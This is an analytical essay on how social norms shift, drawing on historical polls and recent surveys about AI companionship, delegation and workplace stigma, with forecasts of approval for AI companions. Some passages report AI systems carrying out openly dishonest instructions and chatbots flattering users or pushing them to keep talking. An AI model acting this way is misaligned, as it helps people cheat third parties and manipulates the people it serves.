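The fastest rises that lasted a decade or more were between 1.5 and 1.8 points a year, slightly faster than the growth in support for birth control information after 1959. At 1.6 points a year, a view held by a quarter of the population takes about 16 years to reach a majority. Most people already approved of IVF at the start, so its slow rise in approval is not a sign of resistance.

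The steep falls all cover five years or less, and short periods exaggerate speed. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has fallen by more than 2 points a year since its 2022 peak, but has hardly changed since 2019. The drop for animal cloning covers a single year, so we can infer almost nothing from it about long-run speed.

Averages over long periods can mislead too. The share calling same-sex relations always wrong fell by about 1 point a year on average between 1973 and 2021, but it barely moved for the first 17 years and then fell much faster than that average for three decades. The figures up to 1990 showed no sign of the later decline.

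### Histories of the winners

Histories of social acceptance mainly cover technologies that gained it, which makes approval look more certain than it is. Suppose ten new practices appear and four win majority approval, after 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, while the other six still lack it after 50. A historian who studies only the four successes will correctly report that they took an average of 17.5 years, but a new practice drawn from the same population has only a 40% chance of winning approval within 50 years.

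IVF is a popular example for this kind of reasoning. *Scared of CRISPR* uses it to suggest that public fear of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, will also fade. That may be right, but a writer who started from cloning could have predicted the opposite. In 2003, on Louise Brown's 25th birthday, Kiefer compared the early feeling that IVF was "unnatural" with then-current views of human cloning. More than twenty years later, Americans still overwhelmingly reject human cloning.

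The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy birthday Louise* argues that people faced with public opposition to cloning and "designer babies" are "trying to rewrite the history" of how IVF was received, and that the response included wonder and hope from the beginning. The 1978 poll supports this. If most Americans favoured IVF as soon as it worked, it is a poor example of a technology that overcame public hostility, although the 1969 poll suggests there was some hostility before then.

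A list of topics that pollsters chose in advance is less biased than a collection of famous successes. Of the 20 behaviours in Gallup's 2026 poll, majorities call nine acceptable and eight wrong, and opinion is divided on the other three. Most are more widely accepted than they were 25 years ago, though often still not by a majority. Hout's 276 GSS questions cover a much wider range of subjects. Most answers changed over time or differed between cohorts, but some, such as belief in life after death, hardly changed. Neither list is a random sample, because pollsters prefer to ask about things people are arguing about, and both leave out practices that died out before anyone polled about them.

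### Do objections based on harm last longer?

Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm and concrete consequences might be more stable than those based on religion, morality or social convention, which might depend more on the times. Opposition to affairs, which usually hurt a particular person, has not changed, while opposition to sex before marriage and same-sex relations, which need not hurt anyone, has collapsed.

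Data on non-religious people provide some further support. Downey's earlier analysis, *Young Christians are more sex-positive than the previous generation*, found that younger people without a religion were less likely than older ones to condemn most kinds of sex, but on extramarital sex the difference was within the margin of error. If only religious teaching sustained the norm against affairs, the norm should have weakened among people who had left religion. Online dating fits as well. The social judgement that online daters are desperate faded, while the fear of meeting someone dangerous grew.

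The evidence from teenage sex is less favourable. Pregnancy and immaturity are concrete concerns, yet opposition has fallen by 15 points since 2005. Early doubts about IVF also included a fear that the babies would not be normal, but by 2003 more than a million apparently healthy babies had been born. Objections based on harm may therefore last only while people continue to see the harm. That would explain why people came to accept IVF but not affairs, which they still see breaking up marriages.

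Cloning is a problem for the other half of the conjecture. Many people object to it as unnatural, as they did to IVF, but the objection to cloning has not weakened. This may be because hardly anyone benefits from cloned animals, whereas many people know a couple who had a child through IVF. Familiarity could also explain why online dating's reputation improved. In 2015, 80% of those who had used it called it a good way to meet people, compared with 55% of those who had not, though people who liked the idea were also more likely to try it. But familiarity alone is not enough to bring approval, since many Americans know someone who has had an affair and still disapprove of affairs.

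A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as harm. The New York Times' *The Myth of the Harmless Wrong* notes that social conservatives who called same-sex marriage immoral typically also said that it damaged society. One pundit called same-sex marriage a "social weapon of mass destruction". Those opponents would have said their objection was about harm, and it still lost ground. Similarly, someone who thinks an embryo is a person sees its destruction as a concrete harm, while someone who doesn't may attribute the same objection to religion. Calling an objection conventional once most people have dropped it is easy, but it makes the conjecture impossible to disprove.

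The conjecture also came from the four GSS series it explains, so those series cannot test it. As Downey acknowledges, the survey does not record what people have in mind when they call something wrong. To test the conjecture fairly, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, classify those reasons before anyone knew how opinion would move, and interview the same people again years later.

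## Surveys and experiments on AI companionship and delegation

Nearly half of American adults used AI chatbots in early 2026, but few of them said they did so for companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February, in which 49% said they used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. The share of users was 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026).

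That is a rise of 16 points in about a year and a half. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. It now asks everyone whether they ever use one. The change in the question could bias the comparison in either direction, but probably by much less than 16 points.

Five years after the FDA approved the pill, 26% of wives under 30 were taking it. About the same share of adults of all ages were using chatbots daily a little over three years after ChatGPT's release in 2022. But growth may slow, since about seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to try a chatbot in the next 12 months.

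### How many people use AI as a companion?

The share of people who use AI for companionship depends heavily on what counts as companionship. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of adults said they used chatbots "for companionship", while 10% said they used them for "emotional support or advice".

A survey from Elon University in North Carolina produced a much higher figure. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users were "AI companion users" in May 2026. To qualify, a person had to use AI chatbots and to have used them in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

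- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- getting advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing their feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a rude limerick would count as a companion user. About a fifth of these users had turned to AI when lonely, which is roughly 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys therefore give fairly similar estimates of companionship in the narrow sense, and the 27% mostly measures something broader.

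The polling firm Verasight asked a third question in May 2026: "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults said yes, including 8% who called themselves frequent users. That total seems too high for specialised companion apps, and many respondents were probably thinking of a general chatbot. Even among Elon's companion users, only 8% had used Character.AI, one of the best-known specialised apps, while 83% had used ChatGPT.

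The same confusion may affect the most quoted figure for teenagers. Common Sense Media, which campaigns to keep minors off companion apps, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey defined AI companions for them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition included ChatGPT and Claude when people used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that 72% had used AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

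Only about a third of the teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that ranged from romance to practising conversations, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). In March 2026 the organisation asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about particular uses of AI, without mentioning companions. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, and that 37% of those users, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A third therefore seems a sounder estimate of personal use among the young than 72%.

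| Survey | What counted as use | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | "For companionship" | Adults | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | "For emotional support or advice" | Adults | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026 | Any of seven purposes in six months | Adult internet users | 27% |
| Verasight, 2026 | Ever used "AI companion apps" | Adults | 35% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or problems with AI | Ages 9–17 | 32% |
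| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ever used "AI companions" | Ages 13–17 | 72% |

Use also does not reliably indicate attachment. Of Elon's companion users, 31% considered their AI a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it "a lot".

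### Comfort, willingness and expected benefit

No major poll seems to have asked whether having an AI companion is morally acceptable, as Gallup asks about birth control, but some surveys measure related attitudes. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, surveyed young Americans with YouGov in about 2025. Its *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them* reports that 74% were uncomfortable with AI romance or found it unethical. That figure includes people who find AI romance creepy but harmless, so the share who think it is wrong could be well below 74%.

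The institute also found that 7% of Gen Z adults were open to an AI romantic partner. *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a Verasight survey of adults of all ages, found that 8% were likely to some degree to consider one "if given the opportunity". But these figures measure willingness, and many people are unwilling to do things they don't object to.

Far more people expect AI companions to make people happier than are willing to use one. Someone can expect them to help lonely people and still think it shameful to have one. YouGov surveyed 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong for Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company. It asked whether "AI intimacy companions", a term covering everything from chatbots to sex dolls, would improve human happiness over the next decade through emotional support. According to Dawn's *Survey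 finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), an AFP report, 48% of people aged 18 to 24 thought so, compared with about a quarter of those aged 55 and over.

Answers varied at least as much by country as by age. 50% of Indonesians expected a benefit for connection and sexual wellness, compared with 24% of Japanese, 20% of Americans and 9% of Britons. If the Indonesian sample was younger than the British or German ones, part of the apparent age gap would really be a difference between countries.

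| What the question measured | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with AI romance or finds it unethical | Young Americans | 74% |
| Open to an AI romantic partner | American Gen Z adults | 7% |
| Likely to consider an AI romantic partner | American adults | 8% |
| Would consider using an "AI intimacy doll" | Adults in six markets | 17% |
| Expects AI intimacy companions to improve happiness through emotional support | Ages 18–24 in six markets | 48% |

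Opposition to AI romance also rises with income. Among young Americans without a partner, 80% of those earning $100,000 or more were opposed or uncomfortable, compared with 64% of those earning under $40,000. Tolerance of premarital sex, by contrast, started among people of higher status. If a norm spreads more easily when higher-status people accept it first, AI romance may be slower to become respectable.

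### The young use AI most but aren't its strongest supporters

Cohort replacement pushed opinion on birth control and premarital sex towards acceptance, because younger people were more favourable than older ones. It is much less clear that the same will happen with AI companionship.

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report that 39% said hurt and 19% said help. The table shows the answers by age alongside figures on use from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The last column leaves out people who were unsure or said neither.

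| Age | Use chatbots for emotional support | "Help" lonely people | "Hurt" lonely people | "Help" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 23% | 49% | 32% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 19% | 36% | 35% |
| 65+ | 2% | 11% | 32% | 26% |

Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those over 65 to use chatbots for emotional support, but they view the practice only slightly more favorably. They view it no more favorably than people in their thirties, forties and fifties do. The main difference in opinion between the youngest and oldest groups is that 40% of the oldest were unsure. If everyone kept their present view, people who have made up their minds, most of them critical, would gradually replace older people who are undecided.

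Opinion on whether chatbots help with stress is closer to the historical pattern. Among those who took a side, 48% of adults under 30 thought they did, compared with 33% of those over 65. This milder use may therefore become respectable first, partly because younger cohorts will replace older ones.

Young people's pessimism extends beyond companionship. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 14% expected a positive one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative, with Gen Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Fear of unemployment could affect young people's answers about loneliness, or they may know more people whose AI friendships went badly. These surveys don't separate the two explanations.

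### What people think AI relationships should be like

Norms for human relationships do not carry over unchanged to AI. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years. Some rated how two people should behave in seven kinds of relationship, including those between friends, romantic partners, and teacher and student. Others rated the same relationships with a superintelligent AI replacing one person. The ratings covered care, hierarchy, transaction (exchanging favours or payment) and mating (romantic and sexual behaviour).

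Reinecke and colleagues compared the two sets of answers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference between the groups, at any point on the scale, in the share of people who gave that rating or a lower one. It is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. It was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which people rejected whether or not the teacher was human, and 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners, which is still a small difference.

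The answers differed most on mating. People who thought human partners should show affection and commitment often resisted applying those standards to a person and an AI. They also resisted applying norms of care, even to a friendship between a person and an AI. This suggests that AI friendship faces an obstacle that contraception did not. Many people doubt that an AI can be a partner at all, whereas a wife who took the pill was still recognisably a wife.

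The study comes closer to measuring norms than most of the polls do, because participants rated what each party *should* do. But it measured their own standards, not what they thought their neighbours would approve of or punish. Participants asked about a superintelligent AI ten years from now may also have pictured something quite different from the chatbot on a teenager's phone.

### Concealment

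People who have AI partners expect disapproval and sometimes get it. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments, survey answers from 43 people in such communities, and interviews with 13. One interviewee had told adult children and other relatives that the AI was for business. Others said that people who discussed their companions' apparent inner life on Reddit were told they were mentally ill. After the forum attracted public attention, interviewees tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups.

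Single women used the same kind of cover story when they told a doctor that their periods were irregular. It is easier to maintain with AI because the business explanation is often partly true. None of the interviewees had set out to find a romantic partner, and their relationships grew out of job applications, work advice, writing or role-play.

Five of the 13 interviewees had human partners, and four of those partners knew about the AI relationship. One husband had asked his wife to stop, while another interviewee's wife did not mind. In the survey, people ranked their social circle as the weakest influence on the relationship, behind themselves, the AI, the company that made it and online communities. But participants were volunteers from communities built around AI relationships, so anyone who gave up a companion out of shame would be missing from the sample. The study therefore shows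 how people cope with stigma, but it does not show how many people stigma deters.

Stigma around other parts of life may also increase the use of AI companions, even while people disapprove of the companions themselves. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. Some described confiding in it about their sexuality or about depression they hid from their families.

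### Delegation: the advice people take and the advice they would allow

Opinion on delegation depends on the task. In January 2026, YouGov asked 1,133 American adult citizens whether "publicly available AI tools" should be allowed to do various things (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026).

| Task | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 40% | 35% |
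| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 49% |
| Provide medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 62% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 11% | 73% |

None of these tasks has majority support, but people already use AI for most of them. A month later, 20% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots to get medical advice. Among adults under 30, 27% did so, and 28% had told YouGov that AI should be allowed to provide medical information. Unless nearly all the young supporters were also users, some young users thought AI should not be allowed to give the advice they were getting. Among people over 65, approval (23%) was about twice as common as use (11%).

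Use may have outpaced approval among young people because a question about what is allowed covers everyone's use, not just the respondent's. A person may trust themselves to spot bad medical advice but worry that a more gullible relative would not.

AI's role in voting is the least popular of the five, but 11% of Elon's companion users had used AI to explore who or what to vote for, and 30% had used it for legal matters. That is at least 3% and 8% of adult internet users, respectively, because people outside the companion group may have done the same. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 49% of children who used AI had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals.

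Work is the most common setting. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and more than 40% of those under 50 did. These tasks could range from checking a spreadsheet to writing a whole report, so the figure is a poor measure of how much judgement people hand over.

All these questions concern advice or help that the person can still decide what to do with. They do not cover an AI that acts without asking first, for example by moving someone's savings or answering a friend's message in their name. Reinecke and colleagues' results suggest that people would be slower to accept this kind of AI. Their participants wanted humans to have at least as much authority as AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the teacher and the human was the student.

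### What colleagues think of AI users

Americans who use AI at work are judged more negatively for it, and they expect to be. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants who imagined using AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and participants who judged AI users did doubt both.

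In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that they rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than both other groups. Since AI users were rated below employees helped by a colleague, needing help alone does not explain the lower ratings. The difference did not depend on the employee's age, gender or job.

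In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they thought the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, contrary to the other study. Reviewers looking at actual code may judge differently from people reading about an invented employee, so it is unclear which result would hold in an ordinary office.

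These experiments are better evidence of a social norm than most surveys because they measure the disapproval that enforces it. They also show that AI users were right to expect disapproval, unlike the landlords of 1972. Publicising the truth might have removed the stigma quickly if they had been wrong, but because the disapproval is real, colleagues will have to change their minds or leave before the stigma fades.

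Colleagues may change their minds as they start using AI themselves. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) describes a hiring task in which participants who did not use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. This resembles Munshi and Myaux's model of the Bangladeshi villages, where a woman who used contraception suffered a penalty only when she met someone who didn't. On average, 62% of a worker's colleagues are now non-users. If that share fell to 40%, the expected penalty would fall by about a third, even if no non-user became more tolerant. But this assumes that new users would adopt the attitudes of existing users, who may have been more tolerant before they started using AI.

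The penalty also gives workers a reason to hide that they use AI, and the reviewers could not tell from the code whether the engineer had used it. If half of the 38% who use AI at work conceal it, their colleagues see only 19% using it, and the practice continues to look less normal than it is.

### Dishonesty by proxy

Delegating a task to AI may also weaken the norm against cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to carry out tasks in which they could gain by cheating. Requests for cheating increased when people could set the machine a general goal or train it on examples, both of which let them get a dishonest result without explicitly telling it to cheat. Similarly, a taxpayer who would never invent an expense might tell an AI to get the largest refund it can.

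*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, a preprint, reports that delegation had the same effect on dishonesty whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The effect therefore likely arose because delegation itself made cheating easier, rather than because people who wanted to cheat chose to delegate more often.

When people did give openly dishonest instructions, machines were far more likely than human agents to carry them out in full. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human assistant who refuses to falsify a form helps enforce the norm against doing so, and delegating to a machine that complies removes that check. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* notes that AI already manages investments,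 screens job candidates and can fill in tax forms. The experiments don't show how often people cheat this way outside the laboratory, where they may fear an audit.

### How AI differs from contraception

Six features of AI could make norms change faster or slower than they did for contraception. They often affect use and approval differently. The directions of effect in the table are judgements, not measurements.

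| Feature of AI | Effect on use | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| People can start alone and hide it easily | Faster | Slower |
| Other people may bear the harm | Little | Slower, mainly for delegation |
| Employers want staff to use it | Faster for delegation | Unclear |
| Companies can advertise it freely | Faster | Slower if people distrust the companies |
| The product keeps changing | Unclear | Slower |
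| One assistant serves both purposes | Faster | Faster for mild uses |

An adult can begin a romance with a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a woman who wanted the pill had to ask a doctor. Removing such gatekeepers speeds up adoption. Age limits also seem weak. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36% of 9-year-olds have used AI chatbots or companions.

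Secrecy probably slows approval, though, because people can't learn that a practice is common if nobody admits to it. People with AI partners can find one another in online forums, which the secluded wives in the Bangladeshi villages couldn't do. Moving to private groups protects them from abuse but keeps everyone else from learning how common these relationships are.

The medical risks of contraception fell mainly on the woman using it, although opponents also claimed that it harmed society. An AI companion may harm its user, and sometimes a spouse or child. Delegation more often puts other people at risk, such as the patient of a doctor who relies on a bad summary or the honest taxpayer who pays for someone else's false claim. If objections based on visible harm last longest, as the history of opinion on extramarital sex suggests, approval of delegation should depend heavily on how often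 it goes wrong. The same applies to companionship, where the current argument is largely about harm, and several families have linked teenagers' deaths to their use of AI. But IVF became more acceptable as healthy children grew up, and a good safety record could do the same for AI.

Some employers buy AI systems and expect their staff to use them, a pressure that had no counterpart with contraception. This can make AI use much more common than approval of it, since people may do at work what they would not choose to do at home. It could also weaken the stigma of using AI, because a colleague who uses it on a manager's orders does not look lazy, but so far the stigma remains. Acar and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on giving staff access to AI and overlook the social reasons staff avoid it. Employers have no similar reason to promote AI companionship.

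Laws in the United States and Ireland restricted advertisements for contraceptives, but AI companies can promote companionship openly. The social network X has released a flirtatious anime character, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for adults who verified their age. Chatbots can also encourage people to keep using them. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, and 35% said it agreed with them too much. Such promotion and encouragement should speed adoption, but may also make people suspicious. About six in ten Americans told Pew they were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

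Women could expect the contraceptive pill to work the same way each month, but an AI companion can change when a company replaces the model behind it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many AI relationships, with GPT-5, and some people felt that their partner had been censored or lobotomised. Lee and colleagues found that the emotional tone of posts on the Reddit forum had been improving slowly before the update and declined steadily afterwards. Some people moved their companions to another company's model, so the change did not necessarily end the relationship. Others thought GPT-5 was better because it flattered them less.

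Frequent changes also make it harder for a product to earn a reputation. Evidence that last year's chatbot was safe for lonely teenagers is weak evidence that this year's is, whereas each healthy IVF baby added to the record of much the same procedure. Similarly, if polls show approval of AI companions doubling by 2030, some of the increase may be because the product has changed.

Most people who use AI for companionship use the same assistant that others use for spreadsheets. They don't need to buy a separate product, and they can drift into companionship from work, as Lee and colleagues' interviewees did. Enovid also spread as a contraceptive before 1960 while officially prescribed for another use, but a woman knew which use she wanted. With a chatbot, asking for help with an email to a difficult boss can turn into talking about the boss, and then about loneliness. Mild uses such as coping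 with stress may become accepted as the assistant does. Romance is easier to single out, and people can keep condemning it while using the same assistant at work.

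## How well norm change can be forecast, with a worked forecast for AI

No major poll seems to have tracked approval of AI companions for long enough to show a trend, so a forecast has to rely on how fast other norms changed. How much to trust such a forecast depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts of social change were.

### Experts against simple rules

Social scientists' one-year forecasts of social change are little more accurate than those of simple statistical rules. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments on 12 measures of American society, including racial bias, life satisfaction and support for each political party. In the first, 86 teams received about three years of monthly data and predicted the next 12 months, from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams predicted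 the last six of those months using newer data.

The rules for comparison were that future values would match the historical average, follow a random walk, or continue along a straight line. The teams clearly beat all three rules on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the first tournament they also competed with 802 members of the public, and did better on only four measures. Half the teams relied on intuition or theory alone, and they were less accurate than the teams that modelled past data. Simple models did better than complicated ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

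This was a harsh test, because the pandemic disrupted many trends just after the first set of data ended. A year is also too short to distinguish a slow trend from noise.

Trends are more useful over longer periods. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) compared three ways of forecasting answers to moral questions in the GSS. The first assumes no change, the second continues each opinion's past trend, and the third uses a measure called argument advantage. Volunteers tick the general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", that people could use for each side of an issue. The advantage is the share of volunteers who tick an argument for one side minus the share who tick it for the other, averaged across arguments. It counts only arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, which concern harm,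 violence, fairness and liberty.

The last two methods use the equation

logit(future share) = logit(present share) + *c* × years

where logit(*y*) is ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. The yearly drift *c* comes either from the opinion's own past or from its argument advantage, multiplied by about 0.24. The table gives the typical error of each method in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

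| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2016 to 2018 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| From 2010 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| From 2018 to 2021 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Only the last row is a true forecast, which Strimling and colleagues registered before the data came out. The first two rows are reconstructions, and they probably make the argument method look more accurate than it is, because the survey of arguments was published in 2021 and the changes in opinion may have influenced which arguments came to mind.

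In the true forecast, argument advantage correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for past trends and 50% for guessing. The errors were large for a three-year forecast, but the GSS had also switched from in-person interviews to an online survey, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The largest errors included questions about police violence and about free speech for people who advocate military rule. Opinion on both probably shifted after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, events that no trend could have predicted.

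### The generation gap that was supposed to close

One forecast about cohort replacement has now had more than 30 years to come true. In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis examined 42 GSS questions asked between 1972 and 1989. Replacement was making opinion more liberal on almost every subject, but its average effect had fallen from roughly 2.6 points every five years to 1.4.

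The effect was shrinking because Americans born after 1946 were, on the whole, no more liberal than those born just before. For example, support for letting a communist speak in public rose by 8.8 points per decade of birth up to 1946, then fell by 4.5 points per decade. Davis therefore predicted that replacement would keep liberalising opinion, but more weakly, and that the overall trend would depend increasingly on people changing their minds.

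In *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Households*, Davis (2011) projected that generational replacement would stop changing attitudes in about 2023. Schooling had stopped rising with people born around 1949, and Davis assumed that growing up later had stopped making people more liberal at about the same time. People born since then made up 72% of adults in the surveys of 2006 to 2008, and their share was growing by 2.1 points a year. Once they made up the whole adult population, the generation gap would disappear.

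The shift toward liberal views continued after it was predicted to stop. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* uses GSS data up to 2024 and finds that successive birth cohorts have kept entering adulthood with more liberal views. About two-thirds of the answers from people born in 1900 were conservative, compared with about 40% from those born after 2000. Some of that difference could come from the year of the interview, since people of every birth year also became more liberal as they aged. But Downey's *Sexual morality* shows that cohort differences on premarital sex remain large after allowing for the survey year.

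Davis seems to have mistaken a pause in the trend for its end. The youngest people in the 1989 data were born in the late 1960s. Acceptance of premarital sex dipped slightly in those cohorts, then rose to a new high among people born after 1981.

It is harder to judge whether replacement became weaker, as the original forecast said. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, examined 283 GSS variables up to 2018. People born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the variables, and more conservative on only 5%. But that comparison would look much the same if all the change had come before 1946. Davis's other prediction fits some later cases well. Support for legalising marijuana rose from 36% to 65% between 2006 and 2018, and Hout attributes most of the rise to a period effect.

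### Same-sex marriage and the Catholic Church

Many scholars failed to foresee how soon same-sex marriage would become legal in the United States. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) cites scholars who, in books published from 2008 to 2014, thought legalisation so unlikely to come soon that campaigning for it could backfire. They had reason to doubt it, because supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

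The statistician Nate Silver made a better forecast with a linear model. Capitol Fax's *Projecting the future* (2013) quotes his assumption that national support would keep rising by 1.5 points a year. For five states that voted on the issue in 2012, the model predicted average support of 48.8%, and the actual average was 50.1%. A rival model in which support accelerated predicted 53.6%, according to Box Turtle Bulletin (2013). The errors in individual states were larger but partly cancelled out in the average.

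Silver also predicted that voters in 44 states would back same-sex marriage by 2020 (The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Predicts Gay Marriage Will Have Majority Support in 44 States* (2013)). The court's ruling made those votes unnecessary, so the forecast was never tested directly.

The same straight line does worse with other starting points because it allows for neither acceleration nor reversal. National support in the GSS was 39% in 2008, so a rise of 1.5 points a year would have brought it to 51% in 2016. Actual support that year was 59%, which is 8 points higher. In Gallup's polls, support was 71% in 2022, and the line would have reached 77% in 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports 65%, which is 12 points lower.

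Forecasting what an institution will do is a different problem. In July 1965, Gallup asked American Catholics who knew that their Church opposed birth control whether it would eventually approve, and 61% said yes. Of those who said yes, 55% expected approval within five years and another 26% within ten, so about half of all the Catholics who answered expected it by 1975. The pope reaffirmed the ban in 1968, and it remains in place. The only respondents who can still be right are the 26% of the full sample who said the Church would never approve and the 1% of those who said yes who thought it would take more than 50 years.

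Asked a different Gallup question that year, most Catholics said their fellow Catholics wanted a change. They were narrowly right about that but wrong about what the Church would do. A forecast of when most people will accept AI companions is therefore a poor guide to what a church, a court or a professional body will decide about them.

### A projection for AI companions

The basic projection adds two sources of change:

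change per year = turnover × (approval among new adults − approval among people who die) + within-cohort change

Suppose 1.5% of the adult population turns over each year and new adults are 25 points more approving than the people they replace. Replacement then raises average approval by 0.015 × 25, or about 0.4 points a year. A similar gap separated the youngest adults (48%) from the oldest (about a quarter) in YouGov's six-market survey, although that survey measured expected benefit, not approval.

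The within-cohort speeds come from past changes in attitudes. The slow speed is 0.24 points a year, which Rosenfeld calculated as the median for 483 attitudes in the GSS. That figure includes cohort replacement, so it is probably too high for within-cohort change alone. The fast speed is 0.9 points a year, the rate at which support for birth control information grew among American adults between 1959 and 1974.

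The two reversal scenarios also have precedents. Support for same-sex marriage fell by about 1.5 points a year from 2022 to 2026, and support for birth control clinics fell by 0.9 points a year from 1937 to 1947. These rates already include the effect of generational replacement. In both scenarios, only generational replacement continues to change opinion after the decline ends.

| Scenario | Points per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
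|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | +0.4 | +1.9 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| Replacement and slow within-cohort change | +0.6 | +3.1 | +6.2 | +12.3 |
| Replacement and fast within-cohort change | +1.3 | +6.4 | +12.8 | +25.5 |
| Short reversal | −1.5 for five years, then +0.4 | −7.5 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| Long reversal | −0.9 for ten years, then +0.4 | −4.5 | −9.0 | −5.3 |

If approval of AI companions were 35% today, it would be 28% to 41% in 2031, 26% to 48% in 2036, and 30% to about 60% in 2046. Only fast change would produce a majority within 20 years, and it would do so in about 2038. Generational replacement alone could never produce a majority if approval among new adults stayed at 48%, because overall approval cannot rise above theirs.

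The fast scenario's sustained change of 1.3 points a year would be unusual, since only about 5% of the GSS attitudes moved faster than 0.97 points a year. But the table doesn't include sudden bursts of change. Between 1969 and 1973, the share of Americans who called premarital sex wrong fell by 20 points, a change that would take 16 years in the fast scenario.

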